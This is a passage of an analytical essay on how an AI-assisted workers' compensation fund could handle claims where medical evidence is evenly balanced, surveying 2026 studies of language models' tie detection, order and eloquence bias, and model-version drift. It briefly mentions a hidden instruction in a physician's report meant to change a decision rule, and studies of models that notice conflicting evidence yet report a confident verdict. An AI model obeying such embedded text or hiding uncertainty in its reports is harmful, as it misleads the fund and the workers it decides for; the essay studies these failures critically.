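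The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) shows that an institution can draw lots and still give reasons for most of what it does. Applicants receive a reasoned written decision, and those who think the evaluation went wrong can ask for reconsideration or appeal to the Federal Administrative Court. Because the SNSF distributes public money, it must by law use unbiased and non-arbitrary evaluators. The compensation fund could likewise explain why it found the evidence balanced, let the worker challenge that finding, and use chance only for the last step.

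This comparison is limited because nobody has a right to a research grant, so a good applicant who loses the draw has not lost anything the funder owed. A worker whose disease did come from dust loses money he was entitled to, and the only reason the fund can give him is that he lost the draw.

A half award is in one way easier to explain, because it matches the finding that the evidence is evenly balanced. But a decision-maker could use it to avoid hard work. The master in *Stephens v Cannon* gave up too early and relied on the burden of proof, and another decision-maker might divide the award just as prematurely. Parchomovsky and colleagues reject this objection for their windfall cases and argue that an option to compromise would reduce judicial error. An AI with the same option should at least have to show that it first tried to resolve each point of disagreement.

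### Weak claims and bought evidence

Any rule that pays something on uncertain evidence may attract more claims. If awards were proportional to probability, however low, a claim with a probability of 0.1 would receive 10 units. A thousand such claims would cost the fund 10,000 units, although all of them would fail under an ordinary standard of proof. Limiting compromise to claims near 0.5 solves most of this problem, because weak claims would still receive nothing.

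Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 after it introduced the lottery. Many of the new applicants may be good researchers who had thought the old process was closed to them, and the share of applications passing the quality check has stayed at around 60 per cent in every round. The increase still suggests that more people apply when the odds seem fairer or the process seems easier, so the fund should expect more claims and budget for assessing them.

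Lots and split awards also change what each side can gain by buying a second report. The table shows how much an employer would save on average by buying a report that lowers a worker's claim from 0.8 to 0.5, and how much a worker would gain from one that raises a claim from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Rule for ties | Employer's saving from reaching a tie | Worker's gain from reaching a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Worker loses | 100 | 0 |
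| Worker wins | 0 | 100 |
| Coin toss or half award | 50 | 50 |

Under the usual rule, the worker loses when expert evidence is evenly balanced. Tossing a coin or awarding half the claim instead makes manufacturing doubt half as profitable for employers, but it gives workers a new reason to pay for favorable evidence. Employers often have more money for experts, so the change may help on balance. Requiring both sides to disclose every report they commissioned would help more.

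### Can a language model toss the coin?

The fund should not ask a language model to make the random choice itself. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and then, on most settings, picking one according to those probabilities. Telling it to choose at random does not ensure that "grant" and "refuse" are equally likely. It might be more likely to pick the word that came first in its instructions, or the one that followed similar text more often in its training data. On a setting that always takes the most probable word, it would tend to give the same answer every time.

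Nobody could detect such a bias from a single file, but if the model chose "grant" 70 per cent of the time, 1,000 tied claims would produce about 700 awards instead of 500. Odds that varied with the claimant's name or the style of the lawyer's letter would be worse, because the fund would be discriminating between workers while telling them they had been unlucky. An AI that must pick the better of two equally good reports may already be running a lottery like this, whose odds nobody has measured.

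Ordinary software can run the draw properly. The AI would first record its finding that the evidence is balanced, and the fund would lock that record so nobody could change it after seeing the result. A program would then take a number from a public source fixed in advance, such as the next national lottery draw, and convert it into a decision by a published formula. The worker could check the result himself. The fund would also have to allow only one draw per claim, because otherwise an official could repeat the draw until it gave the answer they preferred.

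These steps would make the draw fair, but the AI would still decide which claims count as ties.

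## Can an AI tell when the evidence is balanced?

Every rule for ties depends on the AI reliably identifying a tie. The AI can miss a tie and pick a side, so the fund never applies its default, lottery or referral. It can also report a tie when the file favours one physician, so a worker with the better evidence can lose because of a default or a coin toss. Even the advice to keep weighing the evidence depends on identifying ties, because the AI has to determine when to stop.

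The five views differ on whether an AI can recognize a tie. Those who expect it to miss most ties will see little use in a carefully chosen rule for them, while those who expect it to report false ties will worry that it will apply any such rule instead of reading the file. People also have trouble recognizing ties, as the argument over Joshua Bufkin's four medical opinions showed, but researchers can test an AI on thousands of files.

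### Testing a tie with a small addition

The fund can check a tie the way philosophers check for a hard choice, by making one side slightly stronger. Suppose the AI reports that the evidence in the worker's file is balanced and that either error would be equally bad. The fund then adds one modest study, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of dust as the cause. If the probability that work caused the disease was close to 0.5, it rises to about 0.6, and the AI should now grant the award.

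If the AI still can't choose after seeing the study, its original finding was much vaguer than a close balance. It might have known only that the probability lay between 0.35 and 0.65. The study moves that range to between about 0.45 and 0.74, which still includes 0.5. A range can be this wide because the two sides' evidence is hard to compare. The first physician might rely on tissue from this worker's lungs and the second on studies of thousands of smokers, and the AI may have no good way to weigh one against the other. More studies of smokers would not help much with that comparison, but a specialist who knows how far such studies apply to this worker might.

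The fund should also run the test with an equally strong study that points to smoking as the cause, which ought to tip a close balance towards refusal. If the AI grants the award whichever study it receives, it was already leaning towards the worker. Adding an irrelevant paragraph is a useful control, because a change in the answer would then show only that the AI is unstable.

The amount of existing evidence also affects the test, because the more there is, the less a new document changes the overall assessment. A modest study may therefore have little effect even when the two sides are easy to compare.

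Language models don't follow this pattern reliably. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) described a coin to models either as a list of 64 tosses or as a count of the heads and tails among them. The two forms carry the same information. The researchers picked cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate of the chance of heads for both forms, then added the same sixteen new tosses to each. In four of the six models they compared most closely, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the model had started with the count as when it had started with the list. In a fifth, the estimate moved 2.5 times as far when the model had started with the list.

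Larger models did no better. Across nine models, when the 64 tosses came as a list, they had as much influence as 20 to 53 tosses should have. When they came as a count, the range was 9 to 151. The problem nearly disappeared when models wrote out the counts before answering. The fund could similarly ask the AI to write down what each report establishes before it considers a new document. Medical findings don't add up like coin tosses, though, so the fund would have to check whether this helps.

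### The edges of the band

Because exact ties are rare, the fund will probably treat a range of probabilities, such as 0.45 to 0.55, as balanced. This replaces one difficult boundary with two, because the AI now has to tell 0.44 from 0.46 and 0.54 from 0.56 instead of 0.49 from 0.51.

Suppose the fund's claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the AI's estimates can be wrong by 0.02 either way. With a single threshold at 0.5, such an error could change the result for about 4 per cent of claims. With the band, it could change the finding for about 8 per cent.

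How much this matters depends on the rule for ties. If the worker wins ties, only the lower edge affects the payment, and the upper edge changes the reason he hears. If tied claims receive half the award, both edges affect the payment, but crossing either one changes it by 50 units instead of 100. If tied claims go to a reviewer, both edges affect who has to wait.

Adding a category for "nearly balanced" claims would only create more boundaries. The fund can still choose a sensible width for the band it treats as balanced. If the AI reads the same file several times and its estimates vary between 0.47 and 0.53, a narrower band would require more precision than the AI has.

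### Models that choose a side anyway

Models often choose a side even when they have permission not to. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked models to check claims and allowed four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is not enough. The main test used 150 claims labelled as having conflicting evidence in AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The models received evidence that human annotators had collected, so they had both sides.

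One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models answered that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then tested four more recent models one at a time. The main prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict. It listed four situations that called for that verdict, told the models not to treat conflicting evidence as a refutation, and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". A neutral prompt only named the four verdicts and explained each in a clause.

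| Model | Chose a side, main prompt | Chose a side, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

The wording of the prompt therefore made more difference than the choice of model. When the prompt kept the definition of a conflict but dropped the examples, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well as with the full prompt, while the other two models did much worse.

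The main prompt made models more likely to report conflict, even when the evidence was one-sided. The share of one-sided claims that they called conflicting was 2 to 15 percentage points higher than under the neutral prompt. Xu writes at one point that the main prompt produced fewer of these false reports, but the figures show the reverse. Still, the main prompt corrected many more errors than it caused.

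False reports of conflict can still outnumber correct ones when ties are rare. The panel of three models correctly reported a conflict in 77 per cent of the conflicting claims and wrongly reported one in 17 per cent of the one-sided claims. If an AI with those rates read 1,000 workers' compensation claims, of which 100 were tied, it would correctly report 77 ties and wrongly report 153. About two thirds of the claims sent to the rule for ties would therefore not be tied.

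The models also chose a side in 9 to 29 per cent of 35 claims with too little evidence, so the problem extends beyond conflicting evidence. Kalai and colleagues attribute models' guessing to the way developers score them, which might explain this result, but Xu did not test that explanation.

### Recognising a conflict without acting on it

A model that chooses a side may have failed to detect the conflict, or it may have detected it and chosen anyway. Xu gave each model the same claims and evidence again in a new conversation, this time asking it only to identify whether the evidence contained substantial support and substantial refutation, and to quote a passage for each.

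GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and the models had chosen correctly, they reported a conflict only 8 and 12 per cent of the time, respectively. The question remains open for the other two models, which failed a check Xu had set in advance because they recognised only a little over half of the conflicts they had reported earlier.

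The new question pointed the models towards the conflict, so their answers don't prove that they had noticed it when they first gave a verdict. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that they can notice a conflict and still choose a side. Each model listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave its verdict with the list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and for 18 of these its own list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of the 33 claims on which Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side.

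An answer can even mention a contradiction and still resolve it. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gives such answers their own label, separate from those that leave the contradiction unresolved. If the AI writes "the experts disagree" in its decision on the worker's claim, the fund can't assume the disagreement affected the result. This is another reason to ask the AI about balance in a separate step and leave the decision to ordinary software.

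### Why good calibration missed the conflicts

The panel in Xu's study was fairly well calibrated on one-sided claims, with an average gap of 7 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. But its average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side on a conflicting claim, compared with 0.93 when it chose correctly on a one-sided claim. No confidence cut-off could remove most of the errors without also removing many correct answers.

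These results are compatible because the calibration test measured how often the panel picked the correct side, using only claims that had one. A claim that deserves the verdict "conflicting" has no correct side, so the panel's success on the other claims doesn't help predict how confident it will be on this one. Xu also looked at the probability that gpt-oss-120b gave to each possible verdict as it wrote its answer. In all 57 of its errors in that run, "conflicting" was outside the twenty most likely next words or word fragments. The model wrote its reasons before its verdict, and those reasons had already determined the verdict.

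A compensation fund could make the same mistake by testing its AI only on old claims that a biopsy later settled. Those claims may be much clearer than the ones physicians disagree about, so good results on them would not show that the AI's estimate of 0.5 is reliable for a contested claim.

Contested evidence seems to make confidence less reliable. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small models 920 yes-or-no health questions with a web page supporting the right answer, a page supporting the wrong answer, or both pages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points with only the correct page, 8 with both pages when the correct one came first, and 17 when the wrong one came first. Adding the wrong page to the correct one lowered the models' confidence by only 5 or 6 points on average. One page was always right, so the models' confidence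 did not need to fall to 0.5, but such a small drop suggests that confidence would not come near 0.5 on many balanced files.

A model can also have a good average calibration score but be poorly calibrated in the middle of the scale. The usual measure groups answers by confidence and weights each group by its size. If a model rarely gives a confidence near 0.5, that group is small and hardly affects the total, so the fund would have to examine it separately. To learn whether claims that the AI puts at 0.5 are sound between 45 and 55 per cent of the time, the fund would need almost 400 such claims with known answers, and about 2,400 to narrow the range to between 48 and 52 per cent.

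### Are the labels right?

Xu's figures depend on the dataset's labels, and nobody has confirmed that the 150 claims have conflicting evidence. Xu planned an independent check but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers labelled the same 20 claims. One reviewer kept the verdict "conflicting" for three claims and the other kept it for two, but they did not agree on any of them. According to one further reading, nine of the 20 claims were too vague to be true or false, often because they gave no date or used a word such as "unfair" without giving a standard for judging it.

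Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable answers to badly labelled claims. But poor labels can't easily explain why the same models did so much worse under the neutral prompt, or why they chose a side against evidence they had just listed. The exact percentages are less reliable than those comparisons. In a further check, two services running gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt gave different verdicts on 22 per cent of claims.

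"Conflicting" is also broader than "evenly balanced". It covers claims that are partly true or that mislead by leaving something out, and evidence can conflict even when one side is much stronger. The study shows that models often fail to use a neutral verdict when the rules call for one, but not how well they can tell a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

### Sources, repetition and prior beliefs

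*Whose Facts Win?* comes closer to a true tie, and most of the models it tested seldom abstained. The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and products, with the tables in each pair disagreeing about one detail, such as a date of birth. Both versions were equally plausible, and the models could not have learned the answer in training. OLMo-2 32B assigned abstaining an average probability of 0.2 per cent, while Qwen2.5 32B assigned it 59 per cent.

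Naming a source for each table consistently shifted the models' answers. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, so position does not explain these preferences.

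Such a preference can be reasonable, since a civil registry is probably a better guide to a date of birth than a stranger online. Goldman's list of evidence about experts also includes their credentials and interests. But if the first physician writes from a public hospital and the second from a private practice, the AI may favour the first without anyone having checked whether doctors at public hospitals are more often right about dust disease. The fund could remove the letterheads, ask the AI again and see whether its probability changes.

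Repetition was a more serious problem, because repeating a less trusted source's version could reverse the models' preference. An employer's lawyer adds no evidence by quoting the second physician three times, and neither does a colleague who copies that physician's opinion without thinking. The researchers' extra training reduced this bias by up to 79.2 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences between sources, but it did not make those preferences correct.

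A model's prior beliefs can also bias how it weighs evidence. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were. The models scored a bare assertion that agreed with their training higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. An AI trained on thousands of warnings about smoking might therefore rate the second physician's report too highly. If it then adjusts for how often smoking causes such disease, it counts the same background knowledge twice.

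### Equally sound reports, unequal eloquence

When the evidence is evenly balanced, an AI may also favour the side with the better writer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges. They covered large and small models with more or less reasoning, and included some of the advocates. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each party and had to name a winner.

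The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if skill made no difference. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, the figure ranged from 63 to over 90 per cent.

Suppose that in 100 tied claims the employer always hires the physician who writes more persuasively, and the fund's AI responds to reports as these judges responded to arguments. The employer would win 58 to 71 of the claims instead of 50, although the medical evidence was equally good on both sides. The AI would probably not report many of these claims as ties, because the better-written report would look stronger. The rule for ties would then protect workers least when their employers can afford the most persuasive physicians.

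A stronger advocate may also have thought of better points, so the experiment doesn't prove that style alone had this effect. Suttle and Lillis compared advocates that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case with identical advocates that had not. The informed version won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. Content therefore mattered, but it seems to explain only part of the difference between advocates.

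Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100, so their judgments could not settle which arguments deserved to win. Like the AI judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last.

Judges also differed in how they responded to the number of arguments. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups favoured the side that made fewer. The fund could reduce such differences by having both physicians answer the same questions on the same form, within the same length limit. It would then need to test whether the AI still favoured the better writer.

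### The order of the reports

An AI has to read one report before the other, and that order can change its decision. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in trials between the strongest and weakest advocates. The winner changed in 11 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58 per cent with GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Randomness explains some of these changes but not most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 16 to 18 per cent of trials, although it gave its usual answer at least 95 per cent of the time when it decided the same cases repeatedly without arguments.

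GPT-5 nano had seemed hard to persuade, because the choice of advocate affected its decisions less than it affected any other judge's. The reversed trials suggest that it was largely failing to tell the arguments apart. A fund that looked only for an AI that resists eloquence might choose one whose decisions were close to random.

Health questions produced similar results. When Han and colleagues reversed the order of the two web pages, between 11.4 and 25.2 per cent of answers changed, depending on the model. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes when the page that said so came first and no when it came second, both times with almost complete certainty.

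Order may have its greatest effect when little else separates the two sides. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two incompatible mathematical rules in different formats. When the models clearly preferred one format, they followed the rule that came second 51 to 55 per cent of the time. When the formats were about equally attractive, they did so 68 per cent of the time. The study tested rules for a calculation rather than expert reports, but the pattern suggests that order could also sway a model when expert evidence is balanced.

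The fund can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed amount, because the effect of order varies. The models Han and colleagues tested did better when the correct page came first, while those Wang and colleagues tested tended to favour whatever came second. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that coming last helped written evidence much more than numerical evidence.

Running every claim in both orders takes little computation and catches many unstable answers. If the AI favours whichever physician comes first, the fund should not rely on either answer or conclude that the evidence is balanced. In the cholesterol example, the two answers averaged close to 0.5, but one page was right and the other wrong. A steady answer also does not show that the evidence favours one side, because the AI might prefer the same letterhead or prose in either order.

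### Remedies and what they left unsolved

Xu tested several ways to stop the panel of three models from choosing a side. The table shows how often the panel still chose one on the 150 conflicting claims, and how often it gave the right verdict on 100 one-sided claims.

| Method | Chose a side on conflicting claims | Right on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any one model says so | 10.0% | 67% |
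| Accept a side only at confidence of 0.90 or more | 10.7% | 65% |
| A separate model checks each part of the claim for conflict | 10.0% | 65% |
| Separate check and confidence of 0.90 or more | 6.0% | 56% |

Every method that prevented wrong choices also prevented right ones. Under majority voting, in 13 of the 27 errors for which Xu had all three votes, two models outvoted a third that had given a neutral verdict. The fund should keep a lone neutral vote as a warning, even if it doesn't let one model decide that the evidence on a claim is tied.

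Asking each model, working alone, to list the evidence on both sides before giving a verdict helped three of the four newer ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of choosing a side fell from 29 to 18 per cent, but it falsely reported conflict on 20 per cent of one-sided claims, up from 9 per cent. The improvement was clearer for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate of choosing a side fell from 48 to 39 per cent with no increase in false reports, though 39 per cent is still high.

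Another approach measures conflict in the documents directly. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into single claims and has a model mark whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. One score is the share of claims with documents on both sides. The other is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over the claims. On 2,293 test examples, the method found 90 per cent of the conflicts and correctly identified 98 per cent of the examples without one.

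These results fit Xu's finding that models can often detect a conflict when that is their only task. It is harder to get them to write answers that take account of it. Liu and colleagues asked three models 100 questions on which web pages disagreed, first normally and then with instructions to be balanced. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of claims in its answers that some pages supported and others contradicted fell only from 51.3 to 50.4 per cent. Stronger instructions lowered it to 50.2 per cent, but made Qwen3-32B's answers slightly worse than the ones it gave normally.

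ConflictScore counts documents without weighing them. It would give the worker's file a ratio of 1/2 whether the second report was a thorough study or three lines written after a telephone call. If five physicians blamed dust and two blamed smoking, it would give 2/7 even if four of the five had copied the fifth. The fund could use the method to find files that contain a disagreement, but somebody would still have to judge how strong each side is.

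Han and colleagues trained a program to spot answers that were confidently wrong and combined its warnings with the model's own confidence. When the wrong page came first and the system answered only the half of the questions it rated safest, accuracy was 10.4 percentage points higher than with confidence alone. But the researchers trained a separate program for each arrangement of right and wrong pages, so a fund that doesn't know which physician is right can't know which program to use.

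Training can teach a model to withhold a conclusion, at least when evidence is missing. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) tested models on official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash announced a cause in 17 of 41 cases that the investigators had left undetermined. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on worked examples left 93.5 per cent of such cases open, but it reached a conclusion in only 45 per cent of the cases that had one. After further training that rewarded correct decisions about whether to close a case, it left 85 per cent of the undetermined cases open and reached a conclusion in 81 per cent of the others.

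High scores on such a test can come from a shortcut. Some agencies leave most cases undetermined and others leave few, so a rule that looked only at the type of investigation was right about 83 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case. An AI trained on the fund's old decisions might similarly learn that claims from small quarries usually end in a tie.

Bi and colleagues checked for this by removing the evidence a conclusion rested on. This reduced the share of cases their first trained model closed by 26 percentage points more than removing the same amount of other evidence did. For Gemini, the difference was 7 points. The further training that improved the scores also weakened this response. The fund could run the same check on ties by removing the second physician's report from the worker's file. If the AI still reports a tie, its finding did not depend on what the two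 physicians wrote.

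## Who sets the default, and do models apply it consistently?

An AI that finds the evidence evenly balanced still needs a rule for deciding the claim, and whoever chooses that rule decides who gets the money. Legislators, the compensation fund or the company that trained the model could choose it, or the worker and the fund could agree on it. If none of them does, the model has to choose separately for each claim.

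### Who should choose the rule?

Legislators and courts have the best claim to choose the default, because their authority covers both the workers and the people who pay into the fund. A legal rule can also make different agencies treat similar claimants alike, which was one of O'Connor's reasons in *Greenwich Collieries*. But a general law may fit a particular scheme badly, and its meaning may be unclear. The justices in that case disagreed about what "burden of proof" meant.

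The fund knows its own scheme better than legislators do. It can estimate what each error costs, see how appeals end and correct a rule that works badly. But it has a conflict of interest, because it keeps 100 units every time a worker loses a tied case. The conflict is smaller if workers' and employers' representatives sit on the fund's board, and larger for a company that uses AI to answer complaints against itself.

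An agreement between the parties has the advantage of consent. Two firms that sign a contract may not know which will later bring a claim, so each has a reason to accept a fair rule for ties. The American Arbitration Association requires both sides to agree before its AI arbitrator takes a case. But workers and customers seldom negotiate such terms, and the company that writes the contract already knows it will usually be defending claims.

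The company that trains the model can test a default on thousands of files and give every customer the same starting point, which would help organisations that never thought about ties. But the company doesn't know the consequences of errors in each scheme, and its paying customers are usually the organisations that use the model to decide claims. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) said it gives businesses broad latitude because it trusts that those imposing overly restrictive rules on users would "be less competitive in an open market". That competition doesn't protect a sick worker who can't take his claim to a rival fund.

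Letting the model choose the default allows it to consider relevant facts that a fixed rule can leave out. If an employer destroyed its dust records, it should probably lose a tie even where workers normally lose them. But nobody can look up a rule that the model makes up case by case, and the model might pick whichever default produces the result it already favoured. OpenAI gave a similar reason for writing defaults into its Spec, saying that behaviour is less predictable when a model has to derive every answer from general principles. The fund could instead write an exception for destroyed records into its own rule.

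The fund should therefore follow the law if the law settles ties. If not, it should publish its own rule before it sees the claims. An agreement is a good substitute only if both sides could realistically have refused it.

### Ninety-nine disputes at a crypto exchange

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment on customer complaints at Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The complaints included unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Lemon sends some of them to Kleros, an online service that randomly selects a panel of jurors from a pool of volunteers. The researchers gave language models 99 of these cases and the same decision rules the human jurors used.

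| Model | Customer won | Lemon won |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' results. Its successor, Opus 4.8, moved most of the way to ChatGPT's figure. A customer's chances could therefore change almost as much when Anthropic updated its model as when Lemon switched to another company's.

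The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 of the 99 cases, but Lemon won 84 of those both times. Only four of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7 also won under Opus 4.8, and one customer who lost under Opus 4.7 won under Opus 4.8.

Such a lopsided change is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 11 changed decisions had been equally likely to go either way, a split of ten to one or wider would occur in about one in 85 experiments. However, the researchers don't report running the same version twice, so a few of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

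Their own explanation comes from reading the models' reasons. Opus 4.8 placed the burden of proof on claimants more strictly and consistently, and required them to prove their cases from the documents submitted. It also read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour, whereas many legal systems read an unclear term in a standard contract against the company that wrote it. The change in how it read ambiguous terms is about what the contract means, so a rule for ties in the evidence would not have prevented it.

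The experiment doesn't show which version was right. The researchers compared the models with human jurors, who can also be wrong, and they don't report whether the jurors' rules assigned a burden of proof. Opus 4.8 may have corrected a mistake if the rules put the burden on customers, but if they didn't assign it to anyone, each version supplied its own default.

The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Federico Ast founded and runs Kleros, William George is its director of research, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. The article recommends panels of models, and Kleros sells decisions made by panels of people. The researchers have made their data available, so others can check the counts.

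The Lemon disputes were about facts such as who had made a payment and did not involve opposing experts. Nobody measured how many were close to a tie. The results show that a model's approach to the burden of proof can change between versions, but not how often this would change the result for workers with two sound medical reports.

### A disputed card charge

One of the ten customers who lost under the newer version had challenged a payment of about $60 to an online payment processor, charged to a Lemon card that had been dormant since 2022. The customer pointed out that Lemon had produced no authentication evidence to show that the customer had approved the payment.

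Opus 4.7 treated this as strong initial evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had the burden of proof. It added that a payment to a legitimate processor was more consistent with a data breach at another company than with a proven failure by Lemon.

That last step changes what the customer has to prove. If thieves stole the card details from another company, the customer still did not authorise the payment. Suppose the probability is 0.7 that this happened, 0.1 that Lemon's own security failed, and 0.2 that the customer made the payment. The customer wins if they only have to show that the charge was unauthorised, which has a probability of 0.8, but loses if they have to show that Lemon was at fault, which has a probability of 0.1. Moving the burden of proof to Lemon would not help the customer in the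 second case, because the probability that Lemon was not at fault is 0.9.

The two versions may therefore have differed on the question being decided as well as on the burden of proof. The same could happen in the worker's case if one version assessed whether dust caused his disease and the next assessed whether his employer had been careless with dust.

The dispute was also partly about missing evidence. Lemon was better placed than its customer to produce records showing how somebody had approved the payment. An AI could have asked Lemon for those records and, if Lemon had no good reason for withholding them, counted their absence against it. Applying the burden of proof straight away let Lemon benefit from not providing them.

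### Do models follow a rule when they have one?

Recent models seem to follow clear legal rules very closely. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A car accident had severely injured a passenger, and a court had valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. The judge had to choose between Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap.

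In some versions the judge sat in Wyoming and had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others the judge sat in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which of the two was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

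Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the human judges had followed it 52 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also followed it every time. The judges seemed reluctant to limit the passenger's damages. The law required a cap in 46 per cent of their cases, but only 31 per cent of the judges applied one. GPT-4o showed a similar tendency, but GPT-5 did not. As in the Lemon disputes, the newer model was stricter and the person seeking money did worse.

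GPT-4o was also less consistent in an earlier experiment. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) had it decide a war crimes appeal 100 times, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it, and significantly less often when the precedent supported reversal. Sympathy for the defendant made little difference. Thirty-one federal judges had decided the same appeal, and sympathy influenced them more than precedent did.

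When the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 16 percentage points more often than law students did. That gap could be due to chance, but Posner and Saran suggest that the model may be biased towards affirming. Such a bias would act as an unstated default. If the fund used a model like this to review appeals, a worker with a tied claim would tend to keep his original result.

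These experiments tested whether models follow the law once someone else has settled the facts. In the accident case, a previous judge had written the findings of fact, so GPT-5 did not have to choose between experts. All 200 runs were variations on a single dispute. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's looser standard had only one correct answer, so GPT-5's perfect score there may mean only that it always chose the most obvious reading.

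Models have been less consistent when asked only who should win. Posner and Saran cite research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), who gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 invented legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half the questions, even on a setting meant to remove randomness. Those models are old now, but the contrast supports giving the AI a firm rule for ties rather than a general instruction to be fair.

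### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The fund's rule works only if the model obeys it. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from developers, then those from users. Developers are customers who build applications on its models, as the fund would. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told models to obey developers unless a higher rule conflicted. It gave no authority to instructions inside quoted documents, so a sentence hidden in a physician's report should not be able to change the rule for ties. OpenAI published a new version in October 2026, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the two versions, describes the ranking as "fundamentally unchanged".

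Under the 2025 Spec, the model was to "default to inaction" if two of OpenAI's highest-level principles conflicted. The fund should not extend this rule to conflicting evidence, because inaction on a new claim leaves the money with the fund.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version requires models to be truthful about their uncertainty. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and OpenAI extends the same approach to developers' instructions. A model without a rule for ties should therefore ask the fund for one instead of guessing, though in an automated system there may be nobody to answer.

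Anthropic puts more emphasis on the model's own judgment. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access models, and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. According to Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the constitution's honesty standards include being "calibrated". Anthropic writes in its summary that Claude should show skill and judgment in real decisions, including where there is moral uncertainty and disagreement.

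None of these provisions specifies who should lose a tie. A calibrated model would give the worker's claim a probability of 0.5 and report that, and the fund would still have to decide whether to pay. If the model used its own judgment to break the tie, the default would depend on which model the fund used and could vary from case to case. An AI company can reasonably leave the choice to others, since it can't know how much harm each kind of error would do in every scheme. But a fund that installs a model without writing a rule for ties may not realise that it has a choice to make.

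Models also do not always follow the published guidance. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). In its own compliance tests, the company reports scores in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. The guidance changes often, too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision on 18 August 2026, about ten weeks before the October version.

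### Writing the rule down

The Lemon disputes suggest that the fund's rule has to cover more than who loses a tie. It could read:

- The AI estimates the probability that work caused the disease, whether or not anyone was careless.
- Before giving an estimate, the AI asks for any relevant document that one side controls and has not supplied.
- If the estimate is between 0.45 and 0.55, the fund pays.
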